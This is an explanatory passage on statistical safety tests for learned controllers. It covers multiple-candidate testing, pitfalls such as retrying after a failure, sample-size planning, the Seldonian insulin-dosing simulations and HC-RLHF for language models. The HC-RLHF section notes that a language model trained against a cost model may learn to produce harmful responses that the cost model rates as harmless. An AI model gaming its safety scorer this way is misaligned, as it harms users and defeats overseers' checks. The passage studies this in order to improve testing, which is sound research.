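A user with only a few candidates in mind does not need to split the data. The user fixes the list in advance, tests every candidate on all the records and divides δ equally among the tests. With 5 candidates, a fixed harm limit and δ = 0.05, each test uses 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. The chance that any harmful candidate passes is at most the sum of the chances for each test, or 0.05.

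This sum covers every candidate at once, so the user can reuse all the data to choose the best performer among those that pass. The insulin algorithm did this with its 27 ranges, which an automatic tiling scheme produced without using the patient's records. If someone had first used the records to drop the 100 least promising of 127 ranges, the correct divisor would have been 128 instead of 28.

Testing every candidate on a list widens the bound, because δ is divided among them. For large samples, the t-test multiplier rises from 1.64 for one candidate at δ = 0.05 to 2.33 for 5 candidates and 2.90 for 27. Testing a single candidate on half the data widens the bound as much as dividing δ by 5. On width alone, using 20% of the data to choose a candidate and 80% to test it is better even when there are only two candidates. But a split can lead to choosing the wrong candidate and never testing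 a better one.

Which procedure is better depends mainly on how similar the candidates are. The table shows approximate chances that a good candidate passes. In each case, a good candidate's true harm is four standard errors below a fixed limit, using the standard error for the full data set. In the first row, the other 26 candidates have true harm exactly at the limit, all 27 estimates are independent, and the search picks the candidate with the lowest estimated harm. "Near-copies" are candidates so similar that their estimates rise and fall together.

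| Candidates | All data, δ divided | 20/80 split | 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 unrelated, one good | 86% | 42% | 68% |
| 27 near-copies, all good | 86% | 97% | 88% |
| 1,000 near-copies, all good | 54% | 97% | 88% |

In the first row, the search set is often too small to identify the one good candidate, so testing the whole list works better. In the other two rows, the choice of candidate hardly matters, but dividing δ among the near-copies on the list still makes each test stricter. Splitting the data is therefore better for fine adjustments of continuous settings, while testing the whole list is better for a few clearly different ideas.

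Both procedures are worse than knowing the right candidate from the start. If a simulator or other patients' records point to a single candidate, the user can test it on all of this patient's data at the full δ. The good candidate in the table would then pass 99% of the time.

Another option is to test the candidates one at a time in an order fixed in advance, each on all the data at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. With a fixed harm limit, this keeps the total risk at δ, because a harmful controller can pass only if the first harmful one in the order passes. This method suits a series of increasingly bold changes, but one early failure ends the series even if a later candidate would have passed.

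### What invalidates the test

The split procedure's guarantee depends on choosing the candidate without any information from the test set. This rule is easy to break by accident. An analyst who plots all 180 days before splitting them may notice that most lows follow large dinners, and then favour candidates that give less insulin at dinner. The test days have then influenced the choice, even though the program never used them in its search.

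Retrying after a failure is a more serious breach. If an analyst tests ten harmful candidates on the same test set, each at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% if the results are independent and can be as high as 50% otherwise. Drawing a new random split after a failure is no better, because some days used to choose the first candidate are then used to test the next.

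Analysts can also adjust the test instead of the candidate. With two harmful days in 45 and a limit of 10%, the candidate fails under Clopper-Pearson and passes under the t-test, so an analyst who switches to the t-test after failing Clopper-Pearson has made two attempts. An analyst who raises δ, changes the harm measure or finds a reason to exclude a bad day after seeing the result has also made a further attempt. Rules for excluding days with faulty sensor readings are legitimate if the analyst writes them down before the test and applies them to every day.

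Planned retries are acceptable if the user divides the allowed error probability among them in advance. Three attempts at 0.05 / 3 each keep the total within 0.05. This division may be stricter than necessary. In his 2017 erratum, Thomas left open whether the slightly smaller bound 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ also holds for k attempts at δ each that share search data. After an unplanned failure, it is sound to collect new episodes for the next test. The user can then add the old test set to the search set.

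A program can use confidence bounds any number of times during the search, as long as the final test uses separate data. Theocharous and colleagues, for example, divided advertising records from two banks into three parts. They trained a series of policies on the first part, computed a bound for each on the second and kept the policy with the best bound. They then evaluated that policy on the third part. The bound from the second part was too optimistic to serve as evidence because they had used it to choose the policy.

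### How often a returned controller is harmful

Because δ counts every run, including those that end with No Solution Found, even a correctly run test doesn't tell a patient how likely it is that the new controller is harmful. The share of harmful controllers among those that the procedure returns is

q · e / ( q · e + (1 − q) · p )

where q is the share of runs in which the candidate is harmful, e is the chance that a harmful candidate passes, and p is the chance that a safe one passes. The safety test limits only e. The table assumes the worst case allowed, e = 5%.

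| Harmful candidates (q) | Safe candidates that pass (p) | Returned controllers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 6% |
| 90% | 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 20% | 69% |
| 100% | – | 100% |

The last row describes a patient whose baseline is already the safest controller in its range, so any change increases the harm. With a zero margin, any new controller that passes is therefore more harmful than the baseline. The procedure still meets its guarantee, because it returns such a controller in at most 5% of runs. A pass is therefore weaker evidence when a specialist has carefully tuned the baseline than when the baseline was a rough first guess.

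The third row shows the effect of too little data. With a small test set, a safe candidate is less likely to pass, but a harmful one just above the limit still passes up to 5% of the time. As a result, a larger share of the candidates that pass are harmful.

The worst case applies only to candidates just above the limit. With a t-test and a large sample, a candidate whose harm is one standard error above a fixed limit passes about 0.4% of the time, and one at two standard errors passes about 0.01% of the time. But with little data, a standard error can be a large amount of harm. In the example with 36 test days and a standard deviation of 20 minutes, it is more than three minutes a day.

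Limiting the share of harmful controllers among those returned would be more useful, but this requires knowing q. One patient's records aren't enough to estimate q, which is how often searches like this one produce harmful candidates. A clinic that runs the procedure for hundreds of patients could estimate the share of returned controllers that are harmful by measuring harm after each change. It could reduce that share by improving the search, which lowers q, or by choosing a smaller δ. In the table's second row, δ = 0.01 would reduce the share from 36% to about 10% if safe candidates still passed 80% of the time, but keeping that pass rate would require more data.

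### Language models trained on human feedback

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the split procedure to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

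Their method, HC-RLHF, uses two scores, as the earlier Safe RLHF does. A *reward model* learns from people's judgements of which response is more helpful, and a *cost model* learns from judgements of which is more harmful. The language model is trained to increase the reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. Safe RLHF enforces this limit during training but does not test the finished model. HC-RLHF adds an allowance to the cost during training, like the inflated bound above, and then applies a t-test to the finished model's costs on prompts set aside for the test.

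This test is simpler than the one for insulin because researchers can run a candidate language model on the test prompts and score its responses without endangering anyone. They therefore don't need importance weights or records of how likely an old controller was to take each action.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B), using a public data set with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. To compare HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, they had GPT-4o-mini judge the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts.

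| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear, but the advantage in harmlessness is close to what chance could produce with 100 prompts. Either advantage must come from the different training, because a safety test can reject a model but cannot improve it.

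To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B at δ = 0.1, each time on 1,000 resampled training examples. The procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. But all 30 candidates passed the test, so the result would have been the same without it. Showing that the test works would require running it on candidates that break the limit and counting how often they pass.

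Another experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. The researchers set the cost limit at 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, where lower is stricter. HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. Chittepu and colleagues ran this comparison only once, and they acknowledge that one trial cannot establish Safe RLHF's failure rate. The inflated cost during training may also explain the difference on its own, without the safety test.

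The main weakness is the harm measure. δ bounds the chance that the returned model's average score from the cost model exceeds the limit, but not the chance that the cost model scores harm incorrectly. The researchers also used the same cost model to check whether the returned models were safe. A language model trained to lower this score may produce harmful responses that the cost model rates as harmless. Chittepu and colleagues describe the same problem for reward models, where the score can keep rising while the quality of the responses falls. Testing on held-out prompts does not prevent this, because the same cost model guided the search and scores the test. A stronger test would use human judgements of the test responses, or a second cost model trained on separate judgements.

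The limit is also hard to interpret. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so their cost model learns only from the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Scores that were all 5 points higher would fit the human judgements equally well, so a score of zero doesn't mark a boundary between harmful and harmless responses. A user could give the limit a meaning by setting it relative to the average score of responses from a model already in use, or by having people label a sample of responses and finding the score above which most are harmful.

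## Working out how much data the test needs

A safety test with too few days of data will usually reject even a good candidate. Before collecting records, a planner can estimate how many days a good candidate needs for a fair chance of passing. Statisticians call this chance the *power* of the test, and 80% is the usual target.

### The formula

Suppose the harm limit is the baseline's own average and there are n independent days under each controller. Let Δ be the candidate's true reduction in average harm, and let V_b and V_c be the variances of daily harm under the baseline and the candidate. The estimated reduction then has a standard error of

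SE = √( (V_b + V_c) / n )

With a large sample and δ = 0.05, the test passes if the estimated reduction is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. The estimate varies around Δ, and 80% of the time it is higher than Δ − 0.842 × SE. The candidate therefore has an 80% chance of passing if

Δ − 0.842 × SE = 1.645 × SE

Solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (V_b + V_c) / Δ²

The squared sum is about 6.18. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) gives the same formula for a two-sided test, with 1.96 in place of 1.645. Because Δ is squared, detecting a reduction half as large takes about four times as many days.

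For a yes/no measure, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of harmful days. If the baseline causes hypoglycaemia on 10% of days and the candidate on 5%, the variances are 0.09 and 0.0475, and

n = 6.18 × 0.1375 / 0.05² ≈ 340 days under each controller

If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same calculation gives about 3,680 days, or ten years, under each controller. The candidate halves the harm rate in both cases, and the test needs about the same number of harmful days in each. The first case needs 34 under the baseline and 17 under the candidate, and the second needs 37 and 18. A planner can therefore start by estimating how long it would take to record about fifty harmful days across both controllers.

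The 340 days used to test the candidate must also have settings in its range. If only a quarter of logged days do, the patient needs about 1,360 logged days, or nearly four years. The rarer harm requires about 14,700 logged days, or 40 years, so no single patient could supply enough data.

The planner does not know the true reduction when doing this calculation. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, advise using a pilot study to estimate variability, but not the size of the effect. They recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter. If the planner expects a rate of 5% and the true rate is 6%, the chance of passing with 340 days under each controller is 61% instead of 80%.

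### What these figures leave out

The figures assume a single candidate chosen without the test data. If the search uses 20% of the records, 1,360 test days require 1,700 logged days. The figures also rely on the normal approximation, which Gan considers appropriate from about 30 observations per group. That is far too few for a rare harm, because 30 days at a 1% rate will usually contain no harmful day.

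The amount of data needed also depends on the form of the test. The formula assumes one test of the difference between the two averages. Comparing the candidate's upper bound with the baseline's lower bound instead, each at δ = 0.025, takes about 705 days under each controller in the 10% to 5% case. This comparison is more cautious because it allows for unfavorable chance errors in both averages at once.

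In another respect, 1,360 logged days is too high. Only 340 of them count for the candidate, but all 1,360 count for the baseline. A planner can use the extra days by comparing days inside the candidate's range with days outside it. If the baseline draws its settings evenly and the candidate does the same within its quarter of the range, the candidate is less harmful than the baseline exactly when days inside its quarter are less harmful than days outside. If the harm rate is 10% overall and 5% inside, it is 11.7% outside, and detecting the difference between inside and outside takes only about 455 logged days.

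A fixed limit also reduces the number, because the baseline's average no longer has to be estimated. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a guide to statistical software, gives this formula for a yes/no measure:

n = ( (0.842 × √(p(1 − p)) + 1.645 × √(L(1 − L))) / (L − p) )²

Here L is the limit and p is the candidate's true rate. With L = 10% and p = 5%, n is about 184 candidate days. A Clopper-Pearson bound needs about the same number, while Hoeffding's inequality needs about 790.

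### When no harmful day has occurred

For a grave harm, the aim may be to record no harmful days at all. If the true daily rate is p, the chance of n harmless days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this chance equal to the permitted error and solve for n:

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 298.1, so 299 harmless days are enough to show with 95% confidence that the daily rate is below 1%. If a quarter of logged days are relevant, the test needs about 1,196 logged days. Carter and Woolson apply the formula to cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is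 below 31%.

But a candidate has a fair chance of passing in 299 days only if it is far safer than the limit. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance of 299 harmless days in a row is only 22%. That chance reaches 80% only if the true rate is about 0.075%, or one harmful day in 1,340. A plan that allows some harmful days is more realistic. For a candidate with a true rate of 0.5% and a fixed limit of 1%, SAS's formula gives about 1,990 days.

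The approximation 3/n also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If 60 of the 299 harmless days involved exercise, the upper bound for exercise days is 3/60, or 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that a report of zero events means little unless we know how thoroughly researchers looked for them. A patient whose sensor often fails at night could have 299 apparently harmless days and many unrecorded lows.

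### Why a year is worth less than 365 days

All these calculations assume that days are independent. But an illness, a holiday or a stressful week can affect several days in a row, so each day repeats some of the information in the day before.

Suppose the correlation between one day's harm and the next is 0.2, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further day. The number of independent days that would give an equally precise average is then approximately

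n × (1 − 0.2) / (1 + 0.2)

For 365 days, this is about 243. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 122.

Ignoring the dependence also weakens the guarantee. At a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error is about 22% larger than the one the t-test uses. A candidate exactly at a fixed limit would then pass about 9% of the time, instead of the 5% set by δ. Naqvi and colleagues warn that treating repeated measurements as independent invalidates both the sample size and the conclusions.

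They describe a correction for data that come in groups, called the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of observations in each group, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. With 20 observations per group and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the study needs almost twice as many observations as it would if they were independent. If daily observations are grouped by week and the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is 1.6, and a year of data gives about as much information as 228 independent days.

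A planner can estimate the design effect from the patient's baseline records by multiplying the variance of the weekly averages by 7 and dividing by the variance of the daily values. A result near 1 suggests little dependence within weeks. A few months of records give only a rough estimate, so rounding up is safer.

Drawing the settings independently each morning reduces the problem. If a quarter of the year's days fall in the candidate's range, they are usually separated by other days. At a correlation of 0.2, the candidate's 91 days provide as much information as about 81 independent days.

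Unequal importance weights also reduce the effective sample size, separately from correlation. In the earlier example with three random doses a day, a thousand days had an effective sample size of about 400, so a year would have one of about 145. If a correlation of 0.2 also caused its full loss, about 97 would remain.

### Changing the measure or the margin

A graded harm measure can reduce the number of days the test needs because it uses more of each day's data. *Model-driven diabetes care*, a trial protocol, counts hypoglycaemic events instead of days with at least one. The researchers assumed six events a week and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction with a two-sided test, which required 59 participant-weeks (413 days) per group. If events occur independently, a yes/no measure would need about 616 days per group, because it ignores every event after the first each day.

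Time spent low does not always have this advantage. Suppose lows occur on 10% of days and last 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. If a candidate halves their frequency but not their length, a test on minutes needs about 710 days under each controller, twice as many as the yes/no measure, because the varying lengths only add noise. If the candidate also halves the average length and its standard deviation, about 236 days are enough. A graded measure therefore helps when the new controller is expected to make lows shorter or milder as well as rarer. With a test on minutes, however, a pass limits the average minutes spent low rather than the share of bad days.

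For skewed measures, simulation is more reliable than the formula. *Closed-loop glucose control in young people with type 1 diabetes*, a trial in which each participant used both treatments, used simulations based on earlier studies to plan its test of time below 3.3 mmol/L. They indicated that 20 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in that time. A planner can similarly draw thousands of artificial records from past days, reduce the harm in them by a plausible amount and count how often the intended test passes.

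If the test allows a margin, the planner adds it to Δ. In the 10% to 5% case, a margin of 2 percentage points reduces the requirement from 340 days to about 174 under each controller. A pass then shows only that harm has risen by less than 2 points. If the candidate leaves harm unchanged at 10%, the test needs about 2,780 days with the same margin, so a small margin does not make a neutral candidate easy to approve.

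### Changing the controller or the records

A candidate closer to the baseline has more relevant days, but its benefit is usually smaller. Suppose harm falls evenly from 16.7% of days at one end of the baseline's range to 3.3% at the other. The table shows candidates that keep only the safer end of that range. Its figures come from the simple formula, with the same number of days for each controller.

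| Share of the range kept | Candidate's harm | Relevant days | Logged days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 4.0% | 221 | 2,205 |
| One quarter | 5.0% | 340 | 1,360 |
| One half | 6.7% | 847 | 1,694 |

The best choice here is to keep about a third of the range. A more cautious change has too little benefit to detect, and there are too few relevant days to test a bolder one.

Keeping the candidate close to the baseline matters much more when an episode contains many random decisions. For example, a ten-day episode might have 30 doses, with the baseline choosing between two options with equal probability each time. A candidate that chooses them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average squared weight of about 10,000, while one that uses 0.65 and 0.35 has an average of about 13. This average is roughly the number of recorded episodes needed to provide as much information as one episode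 run under the candidate.

The baseline can also vary its actions in a way that shortens the recording. If the software draws from the candidate's quarter of the range on half of all days, it collects the candidate's 340 relevant days in 680 logged days instead of 1,360. The claim stays the same, but the patient's treatment changes during the recording. If the limit is still the old baseline's average, the analyst must now use weights to estimate that average too.

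In *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, Liu, Chen and colleagues derive the data-collecting policy that makes the estimate least noisy. For a single decision whose outcome depends only on the action, this policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the candidate's probability of choosing it times the size of the outcome. For a random yes/no harm, the square root of that action's harm rate replaces the size of the outcome.

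When this rule is used to estimate harm, it takes dangerous actions more often than the candidate would. Suppose hypoglycaemia follows 2% of low doses and 10% of high doses, and the candidate gives the high dose 20% of the time. The best policy for estimating the candidate's harm gives the high dose about 36% of the time. This requires only about 8% fewer days of data than giving each dose half the time, which hardly justifies a complicated design. Liu and colleagues learn the policy from earlier data, so their method suits a second round of collection, once there is a candidate to test.

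A simulator can reduce noise without changing the treatment. Each morning, before the software randomly draws the settings, the simulator predicts the day's harm from what is already known, such as the waking glucose level and planned exercise. Because the draw is random, difficult days are equally likely under all settings. Subtracting the prediction from each day's harm therefore doesn't change the expected difference between controllers, even if the simulator is wrong. If the prediction is suitably scaled, subtracting it reduces the number of days needed by a share equal to the squared correlation between predicted and actual harm, so a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by about half.

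The prediction must not use anything that the settings could affect. If a patient eats a snack to treat low blood sugar and the simulator uses that snack as an input, subtracting the prediction may remove part of the harm from the estimate. Like other control variates, the prediction helps little with rare yes/no harms. Even if a simulator could perfectly separate days with a 2% risk from equally common days with an 18% risk, it would reduce the number of days the test needs by only about 7%.

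### Pooling patients

A clinic can collect enough days of data much faster than one patient can. A hundred patients supply 1,360 days in two weeks. But passing the test limits only the average harm across patients like these, so a particular patient's harm may still rise.

Days from the same patient also resemble each other. Suppose a clinic tests a candidate against a fixed limit of 10%, and 5% of the variance in daily harm comes from differences between patients. With 14 candidate days per patient, the design effect is 1.65, and the requirement rises from 184 days to about 304, or 22 patients. With 180 days per patient, the design effect is 9.95, so each patient's record counts as only about 18 independent days. One patient never counts as more than 20 independent days, however long the recording. For a claim about the population, the clinic should therefore recruit more patients rather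 than follow the same ones for longer.

If every patient uses settings both inside and outside the candidate's range, differences between patients in overall risk largely cancel in the comparison, but differences in how they respond to the candidate remain.

A planner can also pool records across situations instead of across people. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, study methods that change a controller only where there are enough records. Their algorithm combines the records from situations known to share the same outcome probabilities, even though the values of those probabilities are unknown. Together with techniques that rule out clearly inferior actions in advance, this reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude in their benchmarks. An insulin calculator could pool records from lunches and dinners if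 the patient responded to both in the same way, but the guarantee may fail if the responses differ.

### Limits that no method can avoid

Better estimators can reduce the extra data that long episodes require, but researchers have proved that in some cases no estimator can avoid the need for it. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs an example with two corridors that look identical. An agent can continue in its corridor or pass through a gate that puts it in a known one. The new policy always continues, so its result depends on which corridor the first step led to. The only evidence of which corridor that was is a noisy reward at the end.

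The old policy chooses every action with a probability of at least 1/6, so the records contain every action the new policy needs. But once the agent passes through a gate, the final reward no longer says anything about the first step. Only episodes without a gate are informative, and their share is

(1/3) × (2/3)^(H − 2)

where H is the number of stages. With 4 stages, the best possible estimator needs 43 episodes to be accurate 90% of the time. With 24 stages it needs 143,982, because only about one episode in 22,000 is informative. Running the new policy itself would take seven episodes at any length.

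Jajoo's estimator is given both possible versions of the environment and unlimited computing power, so a better algorithm wouldn't help. But the corridors are a worst case, in which the first step determines the outcome until a gate erases its effect. The effect of an insulin dose fades within hours, so insulin treatment may be much easier to evaluate.

Learning a good policy from passive records can be just as expensive. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that finding a policy within ε of the best can require on the order of

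A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

episodes, where A is the number of actions, S the number of distinct situations and H the number of decisions. With 2 actions, 10 situations and at least 9 decisions, the numerator is 2⁹, or 512. With 31 situations and 30 decisions, it is over a billion. The problem is manageable if either S or H is small.

This lower bound holds even when the data-collecting policy is already close to the best one. In the worst case, the best way to collect data is to choose all actions equally often, but this is rarely acceptable in medicine. High-confidence improvement is easier, because it only has to improve on the baseline and can return No Solution Found. In a long and complex problem, it should return that answer often.

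Assumptions about the records can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. According to *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), finding a near-optimal policy takes on the order of H³ / (d ε²) episodes, where d is the baseline's smallest probability of reaching any relevant combination of situation and action. If d stays the same, doubling the number of decisions, H, multiplies the number of episodes needed by eight. But d often shrinks rapidly as episodes get longer, because some situations arise only after a particular series of actions.

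The main lesson for a planner is to keep random decisions in each episode few. Drawing insulin settings once a day means one random decision per episode, so these exponential limits do not apply. This design helped Thomas and colleagues improve simulated treatment with three to six months of data, although they also used a graded score and an approximate bound.

### A planning table

The table gives the days needed for an 80% chance of passing at δ = 0.05, with a yes/no measure, one candidate and no margin. The last column applies when a quarter of the days fall in the candidate's range and the analyst compares days inside the range with days outside it. A 90% chance of passing requires about 1.4 times as many days, and δ = 0.01 requires about 1.6 times as many. If days are dependent, the number needed is also multiplied by the design effect. Dividing the result by the share of records set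 aside for the test gives the total days of records needed.

| Baseline's harm or fixed limit | Candidate's true harm | Fixed limit: candidate days | Baseline's average as limit: days under each controller | Baseline's average as limit: logged days, inside against outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 83 | 155 | 208 |
| 10% | 5% | 184 | 340 | 455 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 819 | 1,577 | 2,261 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 384 | 711 | 950 |
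| 1% | 0.5% | 1,990 | 3,680 | 4,907 |

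## Insulin dosing: what the experiments did and found

The experiments with the Seldonian insulin algorithm are simulations, which make it possible to measure how often a safety test lets a harmful controller through. Researchers can simulate the same patient hundreds of times, then run each returned controller for long enough to see how much harm it causes. A clinic cannot measure the test's failure rate because it has only one set of records for each patient and never learns a controller's true average harm.

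### The experiment on adult#003

The 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues and the 2019 *Science* paper, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, report the same main experiment. It uses the type 1 diabetes metabolic simulator (T1DMS), which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in early tests of insulin treatments. The researchers chose one of its virtual adults, adult#003. Each simulated day has three meals of random size at random times. Background insulin stays constant, so only the mealtime doses depend on CR and CF.

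Each morning the baseline drew CR from between 8.5 and 11 and CF from between 10 and 15. The candidates were 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area, and δ was 0.05. One trial had four steps:

1. The simulator produced between 5 and 365 days of records under the baseline.
2. An unconstrained learner estimated the average reward of all 27 ranges and returned the one with the highest estimate.
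3. The constrained learner, which is the Seldonian algorithm, tested all 27 ranges on the same records. It returned the one with the highest estimated reward among those that passed, or No Solution Found.
4. The researchers ran each returned range for 500 new days to estimate its true averages.

The experiments consisted of 200 trials. The unconstrained learner always returned a new range, and with little data it often returned one with a worse harm score than the baseline's. Some of these ranges also had a lower average reward than the baseline, although the learner had selected them for their high estimated reward. The constrained learner never returned a range with a worse harm score than the baseline's.

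The two publications differ somewhat on how much data this took, and the later one includes more experiments.

| | Preprint (2017) | *Science* paper (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions | About 1 month | About 1 month |
| Frequent solutions | 100–150 days | About 75 days |
| Solutions at about 180 days | Almost always | Always |
| Unconstrained learner harmful in under 5% of trials | From about 75 days | From about 75 days |
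| Virtual patients | 1 | 10 |
| Harm measures tried | 1 | 4 |

The 2019 supplement also reports clinical measures that the test did not use. Under the baseline, adult#003 spent 1.02% of the day, or about 15 minutes, at or below 70 mg/dL. Every new range that the constrained learner returned reduced this time, even though the harm score also penalises normal readings. Time above 180 mg/dL rose, but from only 0.0583% of the day, which is less than a minute.

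These figures show that adult#003 was a fairly easy case. The patient had almost no high glucose to correct, and every candidate with a better reward also increased the time above 180. The gains in reward therefore came from reducing lows, which the harm limit also required. A patient whose reward could improve only by increasing lows would be a harder test.

### What the safety test changed

The safety test made most of its difference in the first 75 days, when the unconstrained learner was still returning harmful ranges and the constrained one usually returned No Solution Found. After that, the unconstrained learner had enough data to avoid most harmful ranges, and it returned one in fewer than 5% of trials. The constrained learner returned no harmful ranges at 180 days, but this is weak evidence that the test works because the unconstrained learner did nearly as well.

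Thomas and colleagues instead conclude from the same timing that the guarantee adds little delay. In the 2019 results, the constrained learner began to return solutions frequently at about the point where the unconstrained learner became safe. A patient who insisted on the test would have lost little time compared with one who knew when the unconstrained learner had become safe. Nobody would know that in practice, since it took hundreds of simulated trials to find out.

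They also argue that a doctor's earlier restriction of CR and CF to a sensible range was not enough to make the algorithm safe, because the range included settings that cause frequent hypoglycaemia and the unconstrained learner returned harmful choices from within it. The argument is sound, but the range still limits how bad a mistake can be, since no candidate can use settings outside it, regardless of the records.

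### The control variate

A month of records contains only seven or eight relevant days, and δ is divided among 28 bounds, so the t-test's upper bound is more than four standard errors above the estimate. A candidate can pass only if its standard error is very small.

Thomas and colleagues reduced the standard error with a model-based control variate. They set up a second virtual patient in T1DMS, whose responses to insulin were similar but not identical to those of adult#003, and used it to predict each day's harm. When all the weights are equal, the estimate is the average prediction for the candidate's range plus the average prediction error on the recorded days.

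Suppose four recorded days in a candidate's range have harm scores of 3, 9, 4 and 12. Their plain average is 7, with a standard error of about 2.1. The second patient's predicted scores for those days are 2, 8, 2 and 10, which are too low by 1, 1, 2 and 2, or 1.5 on average. If the second patient averages 5 over thousands of simulated days in the same range, adding 1.5 to correct for the low predictions gives an estimate of 6.5, with a standard error of about 0.3.

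The second patient's good and bad days therefore have to coincide with the first's, but its best settings can differ, and in the experiment they did. Its best values of CR and CF cause frequent hypoglycaemia, so a learner that only optimised the model would have returned dangerous settings.

Without the control variate, the results were similar but not quite as strong. The algorithm returned some harmful ranges, at a rate well below 5% and so still within δ. With the control variate it returned none, but a real patient is unlikely to have such a good one. Both virtual patients run on the same software, so they resemble each other more closely than any clinic could expect its model to resemble a person. For a real patient, the results without the control variate are probably the better guide.

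### Other harm limits and other virtual patients

The 2019 supplement repeats the experiment with three other harm measures, using 32 trials for each instead of 200. With the first, the share of the day spent at or below 70 mg/dL, the constrained learner still found solutions but needed more data. The researchers suggest the original score gives a less sparse signal because it is above zero over a wider range of readings. The main experiment therefore needed less data partly because its score counted normal readings as slightly harmful.

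The second measure was the share of the day spent with blood glucose at or above 180 mg/dL. For this measure, the constrained learner returned No Solution Found in every trial. The researchers checked all 27 candidates and found none worth returning, because each one either increased the time above 180 or lowered the reward. The unconstrained learner kept increasing the time above 180 even with a year of data, because its reward still favoured doing so.

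The third measure was the reward, so a candidate could pass only if it improved on the baseline overall. This limit allows more hypoglycaemia if hyperglycaemia falls enough to compensate. The unconstrained learner sometimes lowered the reward, and the constrained one stayed within its limit.

In another experiment, the baseline range for adult#003 was much worse, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10, which causes both high and low glucose. The limit covered only low glucose, but the constrained learner found ranges that reduced both. It needed little data because a poor baseline leaves more room for improvement, and large improvements are easier to detect.

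Finally, the researchers tested all four harm measures on each of the ten virtual adults in T1DMS, with 32 trials per combination. They used the original range of CR and CF for every patient, although it suited some of them badly. The constrained learner's failure rate was well below 5% in every case, while the unconstrained learner frequently returned harmful ranges. Under the limit on high glucose, the constrained learner typically returned No Solution Found, because no candidate could improve the reward within that limit for eight of the ten patients.

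### The replication on adult#008

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* tutorial repeats the idea with different software and a different virtual patient. It uses simglucose, an open-source approximation of a 2008 simulator in the same family as T1DMS. Many of simglucose's thirty patients reach impossible glucose levels within hours at any reasonable CR and CF, so the developers chose adult#008, whose glucose was less volatile. The baseline drew CR from the range 5 to 15 and CF from the range 15 to 25.

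The algorithm used half of the records to search for the best position for a smaller square box within the baseline's range, rather than choosing from a fixed list of candidates, and the other half to test the result. In the first version, the search could also choose the box's size and shape, and it shrank the box until it held only a few episodes, presumably ones that had gone well by luck. A penalty on small boxes did not fully solve the problem, so the developers fixed the area at one third of the original. Testing on separate data gives some protection against such a box, but the test set may also have too few episodes in the box for an approximate bound to be reliable.

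The developers ran 100 trials at each of ten record lengths, from two or three days up to 2,500, and evaluated each result on 2,000 new days. The constrained learner returned its first solutions at about 15 days and returned one in every trial from about 1,000 days. The second figure is rough because the nearest lengths tested were about 540 and 1,160 days. No returned solution broke the harm limit, while the unconstrained learner broke it in some trials with up to 100 days of data.

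The early solutions deserve caution. Of 15 days of records, seven or eight are used for the test, and only two or three of those have settings in the candidate's square. The harm score for a day can reach about 29, and the limit was 5.4. A bound that assumes only that the days are independent and the scores stay within the known range would need at least 15 relevant test days, or about 90 days of records, even if the harm score were zero on every relevant test day. A pass after 15 days must therefore use an approximate bound computed from two or three days.

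Such early passes did no harm here, probably because the baseline was so bad. Its average score of 5.4 is what a patient would get by spending about 19% of every day at 36 mg/dL, the lowest level the simulation allows. A safer range was easy to find, and few alternatives could have been much worse.

The harm limit also made passing easier than it would be in a clinic, because it came from 5,000 simulated days, which no clinic would have. With a real patient, a candidate would need more data to pass because the baseline's harm would be uncertain.

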